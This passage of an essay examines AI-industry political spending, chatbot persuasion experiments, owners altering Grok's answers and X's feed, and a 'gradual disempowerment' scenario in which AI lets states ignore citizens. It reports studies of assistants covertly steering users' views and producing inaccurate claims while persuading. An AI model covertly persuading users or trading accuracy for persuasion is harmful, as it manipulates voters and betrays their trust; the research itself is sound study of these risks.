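The same spending had looked very successful earlier in the year. By July, 25 of the 28 candidates whom Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, one had lost, and two had not yet faced voters. Most such victories are weak evidence that the money changed the result. White examined 171 contests in which AI or cryptocurrency groups spent money and judged that the outcome was never in doubt in 105 of them. She thinks the groups support candidates who are sure to win in order to buy or reward loyalty and to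 improve their own success rate.

### Payments through Delaware

Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reports on Campaign Legal Center's complaint about Leading the Future's two party arms. The complaint alleges that each arm sent more than 90 per cent of its spending in the first months of 2026, over $10 million in total, to two corporations in Delaware. Both corporations had registered on the same day and gave mail centres as their addresses. By October the sum had passed $30 million.

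In *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending*, Campaign Legal Center calls it inconceivable that such new firms themselves provide the wide range of services listed on the invoices. The group thinks they pass the work to established consultants and advertisers, whose names federal law requires a super PAC to disclose. Leading the Future has defended its tactics as legal.

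Nobody has ruled on the complaint. The Federal Election Commission needs four commissioners to open an investigation or impose a penalty, and NOTUS reported in May that the commission had been short of that number for more than a year. The allegation is about who received the money, and the main donors to these super PACs are public. But voters could not learn from the filings which consultants had worked against Bores, and the commission could not make the super PACs name them without enough commissioners to act.

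### The RAISE Act

Companies also lobby lawmakers directly. In 2024, before either network existed, OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying and Anthropic $720,000. Those sums are far smaller than $79 million, but they exclude lobbying in the states, where legislators were writing most of the new rules on AI.

New York's RAISE Act requires the developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. After the legislature passed it in 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul pressed lawmakers to accept weaker reporting requirements and smaller penalties, which made it more like a California law. She signed it in December. CNBC reports that Leading the Future supported the final law because of these changes, but continued to oppose Bores for having wanted a stricter one.

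The industry therefore got part of what it wanted, but the money spent against Bores cannot have bought it directly, because most of it was spent months after Hochul signed the law. If the network influenced the law at all, it was because people expected it to spend the $100 million it had announced four months before the signing. The public facts fit two other explanations equally well, that Hochul listened to lobbyists or that she thought two large states should have similar rules.

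The candidate's bill was already law, in a form the network accepted, so the $8 million spent against him makes more sense as a warning to other legislators. The spending might also have kept him out of Congress, where he could have worked on a national law.

### One law for the whole country

Leading the Future's main demand was federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. Supporters of preemption say fifty sets of rules would slow American companies. Opponents reply that Congress might cancel the states' rules and put little in their place.

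Federal preemption of state AI laws already faced strong opposition in Congress before the network existed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. A second attempt at preemption failed later that year, also because of opposition in both parties, NOTUS reports. In December President Trump ordered his administration to challenge state AI laws in court. The privacy group EPIC has contested every such move since then, arguing that neither a president nor an agency can erase a state's laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

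The most serious attempt at a compromise came in June 2026, when the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would preempt state AI laws for three years and, in return, require the leading AI companies to undergo an audit every six months. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

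Congress had still not preempted state AI laws when Democrats won control of it in November. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the differing state laws to survive but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard. A federal minimum that let states go further would give Leading the Future much less than it asked for.

### Did the money fail?

Leading the Future sought preemption and seats for friendly candidates. It did not get preemption, and it lost its only big contested race in the general election. *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, an opinion article by two campaigners in In These Times, argues that technology money harmed the candidates who took it, and lists Republicans who accepted such money and lost.

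Those defeats are weak evidence, because 2026 was a bad year for Republicans whoever paid for their campaigns. *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Musk's choice in Texas lost, as did two billionaires who ran for office themselves. Public First spent $960,000 helping Rhett Marques win a Republican primary in Alabama, but he lost in November. It also spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman in Colorado, who lost to the sponsor of an early state law on AI. Public First could count that as a success, but the national swing may explain both results. To isolate the effect of the money, a researcher would have to compare these candidates with similar ones whom neither network spent money on.

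The failure of preemption is better evidence, because a swing among voters does not explain why Republicans could not pass it while they controlled Congress. About a year of heavy spending did not overcome opposition in both parties on a question legislators were watching closely. It is weaker evidence about the definitions and deadlines inside a bill, where the industry may have had more success, as it perhaps did in New York.

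### Did it frighten legislators?

A network can deter legislators without winning many seats. Suppose a state senator has a 90 per cent chance of re-election and thinks that $8 million of hostile advertising would cut that to 85 per cent. She may accept the risk if AI is the subject she cares about most, but if it is one of thirty she could work on, she will probably choose another. Deterrence would therefore work best on legislators who were never very interested in AI, and there would be no record of the bills they decided not to write.

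This makes the theory hard to test, but there is some evidence. White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) argues that Fairshake's influence in Congress depends largely on fear. In 2024 cryptocurrency groups spent $40 million on the Ohio Senate race in which Sherrod Brown lost his seat, and Fairshake publicly took credit. The following year Congress passed a law the industry wanted. But White's *Issue 110* (2026) recounts that the Clarity Act, a more ambitious bill the industry sought, fell well short of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate. That vote came before Brown won a seat back in November despite $64 million of industry money spent against him, so senators were willing to defy Fairshake even while its reputation was intact.

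Some politicians defied the AI industry too. The White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop a bill on AI transparency. He attacked AI super PACs in his campaign for the state Senate and won in June. Bores told Sledge that the spending against him had "really served to elevate the issue of AI". However, both men had made AI their cause, and the theory predicts that such politicians would be the last to give in.

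In The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026), Sledge suggests that donors to safe candidates may simply want a few friends in Congress, because a few members can be enough to stop a bill. This would be a cheaper way for the industry to get results, and it would explain why Leading the Future spent money on candidates who did not need it. Kalla and Broockman's experiment, in which supposed donors got more meetings with senior staff, makes this strategy plausible. Any results would show only when the new Congress starts work on AI bills.

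The best explanation for the network's attack on Bores is that it was meant to deter other legislators, but there is little sign yet that it did. Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million left, so it can still threaten legislators, though they now have more reason to doubt its threats.

### Did the rivals cancel each other out?

By July, Leading the Future had spent $24.7 million on elections and Public First had spent $20.8 million. Axios suggested that Public First's growth might reduce its rival's influence. In New York, Public First spent more to support Bores than others spent to oppose him. Fairshake faced no opponent with comparable funds, which may be one reason it seemed so formidable in 2024.

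By the standard of Rawls's fair value of the political liberties, having two rich donors who oppose each other is only a partial improvement on having one. In the town that divided its political airtime by spending, the poor citizens started with 9.1 per cent of it. If a second donor spends as much as the first on the other side, neither donor has an advantage over the other, but the poor citizens' share falls to 4.8 per cent. They benefit only if one of the donors happens to say what they would have said.

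Rival wealthy donors may also decide which questions get attention. CNBC found that the two networks were closer on policy than their advertisements suggested. Both favour some safeguards, and Brad Carson, who leads Public First Action, said preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order" if Congress adopted a comprehensive approach. The networks disagreed mainly over how strict the rules should be and whether Washington or the states should write them. Voters who wanted to stop data centre construction had no comparable network to represent them.

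Yet voters put data centres on the agenda. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that opposition to them helped shape important races. The networks may have influenced what Congress discussed more than what worried the public, and some candidates eventually found it useful to run against the networks.

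## Can control of AI systems bring political power without a purchase?

Leading the Future and Public First had to buy their advertisements, and public filings record those payments. A company that slanted its own AI assistant's answers would not have to pay anyone else to spread its message, so it would leave no such record. The company may have spent billions building the assistant, but it did so to sell a product, and its customers may repay the cost.

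Whoever controls AI could also gain political power without persuading voters, for example if a ministry cannot work without a company's engineers or a government no longer needs its citizens' labour. Some of this has already happened on a small scale, and some is still hypothetical.

### How persuasive is a chatbot?

Science and Nature both published large experiments on political persuasion in December 2025. The larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), appeared in Science. It had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models. The model tried to move each participant towards a position the researchers had chosen, in a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. Participants then rated their agreement with the position out of 100, and those who had talked to a persuasive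 model agreed with it 9.4 points more, on average, than a control group. The researchers estimate that a model combining the most effective methods would move opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who were initially opposed. In one of the paper's experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained a month later.

The models persuaded mainly by producing many factual claims. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27 per cent more persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as possible, whereas tailoring arguments to the individual never added more than one point. How a company refines a model after its initial training also mattered a great deal. Two equally large versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points. This could give the leading companies an advantage. But the researchers also made a small, free model as persuasive as the older GPT-4o by having a second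 model choose the best of at least a dozen replies each time.

More persuasive models were usually less accurate. Across the study, the researchers' automated checks rated 81 per cent of the models' claims as accurate. But when the newer GPT-4o was told to rely on facts, only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making so many claims rather than the reason people changed their minds. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive.

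In one of the Nature experiments by Lin and colleagues, more than 2,300 Americans chatted with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). The chat raised support for the model's candidate by two or three points out of 100, and about a third of that increase remained a month later. On a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effect reached ten points or more, which fits the earlier finding that campaigns are more persuasive in referendums. In the United States, Canada and Poland, models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than models arguing for their opponents. Participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025, *Artificial intelligence*), but voters outside the experiments might not.

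Chatbots can also be more persuasive than skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, matched AI models against 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes, but the models still moved opinions 4.6 points further. The advantage disappeared when the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person. The AI's effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. A chatbot might therefore change someone's vote in the week before an election, but probably not several months earlier.

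In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) gave 14,779 British adults the chance to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, people who had talked to a persuasive model were 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had chatted about something else. The extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported the cause, and the approaches that changed the most minds did not produce the most signatures. A party could therefore use AI to get its own supporters to act without converting any opponents. However, signing a petition takes only a minute or two, and the experiments did not test whether people would go out and vote.

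If rival campaigns rented equally good chatbots, their efforts might cancel out. In their study of debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying the chatbots would still have an advantage, because they could decide which positions their models argue for. The companies would not have to pay anyone for this influence.

### What happens in ordinary use?

The people in these experiments were taking paid surveys, and researchers had arranged their political conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what a company could do in secret. They built an AI assistant and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the assistant began arguing against some participants' existing views on universal basic income, a regular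 government payment to everyone, but only when the conversation offered a natural opening. The other participants had an ordinary assistant throughout, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation on the same subject.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on the policy, the open conversation would have shifted support by about 21 percentage points. The covert campaign would have shifted it by about one point, too little to distinguish from zero in a study of this size.

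Part of the reason is that 40 per cent of the covert group never encountered basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the assistant's home page. Those who did encounter it changed their views only about a fifth as much as people who had the open conversation, probably because a passing remark is less persuasive than a sustained argument. In a typical covert conversation the assistant wrote 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one.

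Participants in the covert group also rated the assistant as slightly more biased than the others did, and were slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that a chatbot persuades people less when they think it is politically biased. A company that pushed harder would therefore risk losing both customers and persuasiveness.

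This is good evidence that a company could not easily persuade its users in secret on a subject they had not raised. It does not rule out small gains, or larger ones from a more determined effort, because the researchers told the assistant to be subtle and did not train it to persuade. A shift of one point would be larger than the effect of Fox News on the Republican vote. But this comparison exaggerates what a company could achieve, because the assistant always argued against the user's view. A company pushing everyone in the same direction would gain nothing from users who already agreed. If half of them did, a one-point shift among the rest would be half a point overall.

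### Who sets the answers?

A user who asks an assistant about an election gives it an opportunity to influence their vote. Such questions are a small share of what people ask. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for late September 2026, as the midterm elections approached. About 0.51 per cent of American conversations with its assistant, Claude, concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 per cent asked for a voting recommendation. In Anthropic's sample of 250,000 conversations, that is roughly 1,275 and 25. But these are shares of conversations, not of people. If someone had 200 conversations with Claude that autumn and asked about the election in only one, their share would be close to the first figure, but that one answer might still decide their vote.

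The owner of an AI assistant can change its answers for everyone at once. In May 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa during conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions, so the incident shows that a single change can affect many conversations, but not that Musk wanted this one.

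Clearer evidence of an owner's involvement comes from two months later. The New York Times, in *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* (2025), reported that when a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, it answered misinformation and disinformation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it. The next day, Grok's answer was low birth rates. The newspaper also put a set of political questions to successive versions of Grok and found that the company's changes had moved more than half of the answers to the right.

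At least one owner, Musk, has changed a chatbot's political answers, but nobody has measured whether the new answers changed anyone's opinions. His public complaints made the change easy to notice. A more discreet owner would be harder to catch, although Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders could regularly ask a chatbot the same questions and compare its answers.

### Who orders the feed?

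Outsiders cannot check a social media feed so easily, because every user sees a different selection of other people's posts. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the feed of X, formerly Twitter, which Musk bought in 2022. For seven weeks in 2023, nearly 5,000 American users saw either the newest posts first or a selection ranked by X's algorithm, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026).

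Users who switched to the algorithm became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the algorithm off had little effect in the other direction. The University of St.Gallen attributes this to users continuing to follow accounts they had found through the algorithm, many of which belonged to conservative activists. The experiment had no effect on which party users said they supported.

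Nature Asia reports that the algorithm showed users more posts by conservatives and activists and fewer from traditional news outlets. Users engaged more with the site when the algorithm was on, so it may have promoted whatever held their attention. The shift in content does not prove that Musk designed the algorithm to help Republicans.

*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) compares what real Twitter users saw with what they would have seen without any ranking, and reports that the algorithm gave Musk disproportionately more exposure. Popular accounts often gain from ranking, but Platformer, a technology newsletter, reported in February 2023 that Musk had also ordered his engineers to boost his posts.

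The owner of a feed may be able to change it without users realising. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes a ten-day experiment with 1,256 people, in which researchers showed some participants more posts expressing hostility towards political opponents and others fewer. The change affected how participants felt about the other party, although they had little understanding of what the researchers had done to their feeds.

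Experiments have shown that a feed can change political opinions, and reporters have found that an owner intervened in one. Nobody has yet shown that an owner adjusted a feed to win a particular political decision and succeeded.

### Expertise that governments lack

Persuasion leaves the final decision to voters or officials. A company can affect a decision more directly when a government cannot carry out its policy without the company's help.

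In spring 2020 many governments wanted phone apps that would warn people who had been near someone with COVID-19. Apple and Google, whose software runs on nearly every smartphone, built a free tool for such apps that kept the record of each user's encounters on that user's phone. The British government wanted to collect these records in a central database, where health officials could study how the disease was spreading. It built its own app, which detected only about 4 per cent of nearby iPhones in a trial because Apple limits what an app can do when it is not on the screen. In June the government switched to the companies' tool. France kept its central database and did not use the tool.

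The companies paid no official, and their design protected privacy better than Britain's did. Stevens, Kraaijeveld and Sharon (2024), in *Sphere transgressions*, use the case to show why privacy law is not enough. They argue that focusing on privacy can help such companies expand, because a tool that respects privacy can still give them a role in running public health.

Stevens and colleagues adapt Walzer's theory by proposing an additional sphere, the digital, whose main good is digital products and expertise. People should earn this good by merit, so Apple and Google may deserve their lead in making phones. But hospitals, schools and ministries increasingly want digital solutions to their problems, and digital expertise has become what Walzer called a dominant good. Companies that have it gain a say over medicine, education or government that they did not earn by the rules of those spheres.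 Stevens and colleagues call this a *sphere transgression*. The risks they discuss include public services getting too little in return, companies reshaping those services to suit themselves, and governments coming to depend on companies for basic functions. Colombia's national civic registry, for example, uses an identification system owned by a French security company.

In this theory the dominant good is expertise rather than money. Sharon (2021), in *From hostile worlds to multiple spheres*, had already complained that critics of technology companies in health care tend to look only for the market intruding on medicine. The companies usually defend their role on other grounds. Apple's chief executive said the company was "democratizing" health data, and Google's sister company Verily promised to help doctors manage the growing amount of it. Sharon does not take these statements at face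 value but thinks critics who watch only for profit will miss other kinds of influence.

The theory has several weak points, some of which Stevens and colleagues raise. Digital technology is used in every part of society, so it may not be a separate sphere as medicine is. They reply only that treating it as one is useful. They also concede that technology companies owe some of their success to manipulating customers and buying up rivals, which makes their lead look less deserved. Governments often invite the companies in, hoping technology will make up for a shortage of nurses or teachers. Outside expertise can also improve a sphere. Ortolani, whose work they introduce, gives the example of Facebook's Oversight Board, which brought legal expertise into the running of a technology company.

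Walzer's own rule also permits more than they suggest, because expertise is often directly relevant to the task. Apple's engineers know better than any minister how an iPhone's radio works, but they have no special authority on the political question of whether a health service should hold a central record of people's contacts. On this reading, the transgression began when the companies settled that question for Britain through their technical choices.

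The influence in this case is documented. Two companies narrowed the choices of an elected government, which then changed its policy. But the case concerned a single app, and France showed that a government could still refuse if it was willing to accept a less effective app.

### Do Rawls's principles apply to AI systems?

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, approaches such systems through Rawls instead of Walzer. Rawls meant his principles of justice for the *basic structure* of society, his term for the main institutions that shape people's chances in life, such as the constitution, the courts and the economy. In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Gabriel points out that these institutions consist of technology as well as people and rules, and that AI increasingly affects how they work. A court may use software to help decide who gets bail, and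 a welfare office to look for fraud. He concludes that AI systems in such roles must meet a standard of public justification, support citizens' rights and promote fair outcomes, with particular attention to the worst off.

Gabriel's requirement of public justification applies however the person in charge of a system came by that position. If a salaried engineer tilted the decisions of a benefits system, the requirement would apply to her system as much as to a billionaire's. Rawls's guarantee of fair value has little bearing on her case because it compares citizens of different classes.

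The scope of the argument is less clear. If any software belongs to the basic structure, a ministry's benefits system does, but an assistant that people consult about both cooking and voting is a harder case. Newspapers also influence politics, yet few liberals would require an editor to justify every editorial to the whole public. Gabriel's argument is about what justice requires of AI systems, and it does not show how much power anyone has gained from them.

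### If the state no longer needs its citizens' work

Citizens have some power over their government because it needs them. They pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army, and they can strike, emigrate or refuse orders if it treats them badly enough. Even a dictator needs the support of enough soldiers and officials. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that AI could remove much of this power without anyone seizing control. If machines did most of the work, the state could get its revenue from the companies that owned them, and could run its offices and perhaps its army with few people. It would then have less reason to listen to its citizens.

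Suppose a government gets $75 of every $100 in revenue from taxes on wages and what workers buy, and $25 from taxes on company profits. A general strike would threaten most of its revenue. Now suppose AI replaces so many workers that the government gets $25 from workers and $75 from companies. It would lose less from a strike than if a few large AI firms left. Like the polluting firms that Robeyns describes, these AI firms could get the policies they want by threatening to leave, without giving politicians any money. Kulveit and colleagues expect such changes to reinforce one another, since companies that grow richer through AI can also press for laws that favour them.

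States funded by oil are the nearest historical comparison, because they too can raise money without much help from most citizens. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, found that countries with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over much longer periods and found no such effect. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

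Norway's example suggests the best objection to Kulveit and colleagues, which is that people can vote whether or not they work. Pensioners do little paid work, but politicians court them because so many of them vote. If AI put most people out of a job, they would lose the power that comes from their labor but keep the vote, which is more important, and they could elect a government that taxed the AI companies and shared out the money.

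A defender of the argument can reply that votes matter only while officials and soldiers respect the result. At present, a leader who wanted to ignore an election would need many people to go along with it, and some would refuse, but machines in their place might obey. Pensioners are also an imperfect comparison, because the state still needs the workers they live among, including their own children. The objection therefore holds only as long as citizens can count on the people or machines that carry out the government's orders. It hardly applies in countries where people have no effective vote.

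AI has not yet replaced enough workers anywhere to test this argument. Replacing them would also be a borderline case of conversion, because companies might do it to cut costs, with no political aim.

### Voters who can be copied

In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) consider what would happen if some voters were not human. They start from the two capacities that make citizens equals in Rawls's theory, the capacity for justice and the capacity to pursue an idea of a good life. They argue that neither requires feelings or conscious experience, so an AI system could in principle qualify. They do not think that any present system does, or that a future one will unless somebody deliberately designs it to.

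An AI system that qualified would have a claim to political equality, which in a democracy normally includes a vote. But the rule of one person, one vote depends on persons being easy to count, and an AI system might split into as many identical copies as the supply of computing power allowed, merge them again or restore itself from an old backup. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar ask how many votes such a system should have but do not answer the question.

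Computing power would turn into votes if every copy of an AI system that qualified to vote had its own vote. Suppose a company runs 11,000 copies of such a system in Birch, which has 10,000 human voters. The copies could outvote the humans. Neither a ban on vote-buying nor Birch's cap on campaign gifts would apply, because the company would have bought only computers, which anyone may buy, and nobody would have sold a vote. The copies would be free to vote as they liked, but the company could choose to copy a system that was likely to vote the way it wanted.

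Giving all the copies a single vote between them would prevent this. But a copy that had lived its own life for ten years would then share a vote with thousands of others, despite having the same two capacities as a human with her own vote. Denying votes to every AI system would be simpler, and since 2022 about a dozen US states have considered bills to rule out legal personhood for AI. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think a liberal society could not fairly exclude a system that had both capacities. They would accept it as a person and then rethink what such different kinds of person owe one another, perhaps under separate constitutions. Rawls assumed that people's powers are similar enough that none of them can dominate the rest, which may not be true of someone who can multiply at will.

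## When does influence become control?

The company with 11,000 copied voters would control Birch, while the quarry owner in Alder who improves his odds with a phone call has only influence. Most real cases fall between these two, and philosophers judge them by different tests.

Suppose a firm called Larkfield makes an AI assistant that 40 per cent of voters use every week and that answers political questions fairly. Its founder owns most of the firm and has a fortune of $30 billion. In an election year, Larkfield legally spends $50 million backing candidates in 60 of the 400 races for the national legislature, and the candidates it backs win 20 of those 60. Larkfield, which has revenue of $10 billion, also opposes a bill that would fine AI firms up to 5 per cent of their revenue for breaking safety rules, or up to $500 million in its case. The bill passes, but with a maximum fine of $1 million.

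Rawls would compare the founder with, say, a nurse who is equally talented and equally interested in politics. The founder almost certainly had a much better chance of changing the bill, and her wealth explains most of the difference, so the country has failed to secure the fair value of the political liberties. It would have failed even if the bill had passed unchanged.

Walzer would want to know why the legislators cut the fine. If Larkfield's engineers convinced them that firms would hide faults to avoid a huge penalty, the firm's expertise was relevant to the decision. If the legislators feared $833,000 of hostile advertising, the firm got a weaker law merely because it had money. Legislators may have had different reasons. Walzer would not object to the assistant, which people use because it is useful.

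Under a test of control, Larkfield goes too far only if its opponents cannot win even when they are numerous and well organised. They won 40 of the 60 races and passed the bill. So the complaint that the wealthy "usually control political life", which Freiman quotes from Rawls, does not fit Larkfield. But Larkfield may still have controlled one clause of the bill, the size of the fine. That depends on whether its opponents could have restored the 5 per cent figure by campaigning for it.

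### Should everyone have equal influence?

In *Equality, Democracy, and Constitution* (1990), Dworkin distinguished a citizen's impact on politics from her influence. Her impact is the difference she can make on her own, by voting. Her influence also includes the difference she makes by leading other people to vote or think as she does. The founder and the nurse have equal impact because each has one vote. Dworkin thought equal impact was too weak a standard for a democracy, because a citizen keeps her impact even when the government censors her, or when her rival owns a newspaper and she cannot afford a copy.

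Dworkin also rejected equal influence as an ideal. Suppose that wealth is fairly distributed, and that the nurse has studied AI safety for so long that hundreds of her neighbours ask her how to vote. If influence ought to be equal, her society has a defect and should try to reduce her influence, although she earned it by knowing more. Citizens who accepted the ideal would have to stop arguing once they had persuaded their share of the public, even if they were right. Dworkin called such campaigning a "pointless minuet of deference". He objected to the influence of someone as rich as a Rockefeller for different reasons. He thought that nobody should have so much money, and that the influence helps its owner keep and multiply other unfair advantages.

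This is a good objection to strict equality of influence, but it barely affects Rawls's view. He compares only people with similar gifts and motivation, so he allows the nurse more influence than her neighbours. If the founder's fortune were just, Dworkin would need a new reason to object to her influence, but Rawls would still object that she had a better chance than the nurse to influence politics. The example of the town that divided its airtime by spending supports Rawls, because the donor crowded out the poor citizens regardless of how he got his money.

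The philosopher T. M. Scanlon takes a position close to Rawls's. According to Brouwer's review of *Why Does Inequality Matter?* (2018), Scanlon thinks politics is unfair when wealth gives the rich a greater capacity to influence officials or a better chance of winning office. He does not require that everyone be equally likely to succeed. A candidate who wants to ban coffee will lose however much airtime he gets, and his loss is not unfair. But giving everyone the money for a basic campaign would not be enough, because richer citizens could still spend more and would have better chances.

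Scanlon also thinks a political system can fail people even when access to influence is equal. If most voters can afford private schools, they may refuse to pay for the public schools that the rest need. Similarly, Larkfield's customers might vote down help for the people whose jobs its assistant had replaced. Those people would have a complaint, but not about the founder's influence.

Rawls and Scanlon both look at opportunities for influence, but a case from Australia suggests that this may be too narrow. From 1962 to 1983, First Nations citizens had the right to vote but, unlike other Australians, no legal duty to do so. PhilEvents' *Political Equality of What?*, the announcement of a talk at the University of Melbourne, argues that this made them unequal because they had less influence on elections, although they were just as free to vote. A defender of Rawls could reply that the wrong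 lay in a law that treated them as lesser members of the country. If actual influence matters, then whether Larkfield's advertisements had discouraged people from voting would matter too.

### Unfair influence without control

The philosopher Niko Kolodny offers a reason why the nurse can object to the founder's influence even if it falls far short of control. In *The Pecking Order*, which Sharp (2023) reviews in *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?*, he argues that people have a basic claim not to stand below others in a social hierarchy. The state threatens to violate that claim because officials have far more power than the people they govern. Kolodny thinks officials need not be our superiors if certain conditions hold, mainly that everyone has an equal opportunity for "informed, autonomous influence" over how officials use their power. Many voting systems could satisfy this condition,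 but only with limits on inequality of wealth, because people can convert wealth into influence.

In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, Kolodny (2025) distinguishes having power over someone from having more power than that person has. The founder has power over the nurse if she can change the laws the nurse lives under. She has more power than the nurse if she can sway legislators and the nurse cannot, even if nothing she does affects the nurse. Kolodny thinks the nurse has a complaint in either case.

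Kolodny's theory helps with a problem in the argument from self-respect, which is a stronger objection to control than to influence. The quarry owner's neighbours in Alder can object that councillors answer his calls and not theirs, whether or not he could impose his will on them. But Sharp points out that Kolodny does not say which of a person's interests suffers when she ranks lower in a hierarchy. Someone who sees no harm in having less influence than the founder will therefore find little in Kolodny's theory to change their mind.

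Kolodny also holds that only human beings can be superior or inferior to one another, so the nurse's complaint is about the founder rather than the firm. If a million pension savers owned Larkfield in equal shares, her complaint would be about the executives who decided how to spend the firm's money, and a tax on the owners' fortunes would not address it.

Equal influence does not rule out control. If citizens with equal influence voted to put Larkfield in charge of the government permanently, they would have created control by a fair procedure. Sharp considers the objection that a slave who joins a million others in choosing their next master is hardly freer as a result. He thinks Kolodny can answer it because, besides equal influence, Kolodny's theory requires regular elections and officials with no more discretion than their jobs justify.

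### Power that nobody uses

*A Neo-Republican Argument for Limitarianism* (Icardi, 2023) describes two citizens, Politico and Apolitico. Politico has modest means and spends everything he has on politics. Apolitico is very rich but spends nothing on politics, which bores him. Politico has more influence, yet Icardi thinks Apolitico dominates him, because Apolitico could intervene whenever he liked. Republican theorists likewise think that a master dominates a slave even if he never gives an order.

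Icardi would set a limit on wealth at the level where it lets people dominate public decisions despite formal barriers, such as caps on donations. She gives two reasons why these barriers fail against the very rich. Officials cannot trace every political use of money, and trying might mean prying into people's spending. And a government may drop a tax because it expects the rich to move their capital abroad, even if they never say they would.

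Icardi's limit would depend on what other citizens own, because a threat to move capital carries little weight if the person making it has only slightly more capital than everyone else. *The Limits of Limitarianism*, by Caranti and Alì, describes a family of similar views, on which extreme wealth is a problem only when the gap between people has bad consequences. Icardi's limit would also be fairly high, though she leaves the exact figure to empirical research. The essay on the Blog of the APA, by contrast, describes a fairly low cap as the standard proposal for separating wealth from power. Icardi rejects Robeyns's threshold, the amount a person needs to flourish, because someone with less than that could still dominate politics and might care more about power than comfort.

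To apply this test to Larkfield, suppose the country adopts Birch's rules on political money. The firm can no longer spend $50 million on campaigns, but the founder can still threaten to move 20,000 jobs abroad. If legislators would still cut the fine, her fortune is over Icardi's limit, even if Larkfield has never spent money on an election.

Icardi moves too quickly from unequal opportunities to domination. She adopts Pettit's definition, on which people control a decision when they have some influence over it and use that influence to push it in a particular direction. Larkfield pushed the fine downwards, so it had some control in Pettit's sense, even if its opponents could have beaten it. If Apolitico could only buy advertisements that voters might ignore, Politico could complain about unequal chances, but Apolitico would not dominate him. Apolitico would dominate him if he could get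 his way however people voted.

### A rival with as much money

Now suppose another AI firm spends $50 million against Larkfield in the same 60 races. This may cancel Larkfield's advantage over supporters of the bill, and it makes Larkfield even less likely to gain control. Rawls, Scanlon and Kolodny would still object, because the nurse now has less influence than two founders instead of one.

The rivals might still control a question they agree on. Suppose 70 per cent of voters want a tax on computer chips, but both firms oppose it and nobody can afford to run without support from one of them. Voters can choose between the two firms' positions on safety fines, but they cannot get the tax. Someone who examined each firm separately would miss this, because each has a powerful opponent. A test of control therefore has to cover groups with a shared interest, even if their members never speak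 to each other.

### A tilted assistant

Suppose instead that Larkfield has no rival but secretly adjusts its assistant to favour its own side in a referendum on AI rules. The eight-week experiment on covert persuasion gives a rough idea of the effect.

If half of Larkfield's users already agree with the firm, and covert arguments shift the rest by one percentage point, Larkfield's support among all voters rises by 0.2 points (0.4 × 0.5 × 1). If a tenth of users also ask the assistant how to vote, and an open conversation shifts those who disagree by 21 points, that adds about 0.4 points (0.04 × 0.5 × 21). The total gain of 0.6 points would win Larkfield a referendum it was going to lose by 50.5 to 49.5, but not one it was going to lose by 55 to 45, so the firm would have influence over the result but not control.

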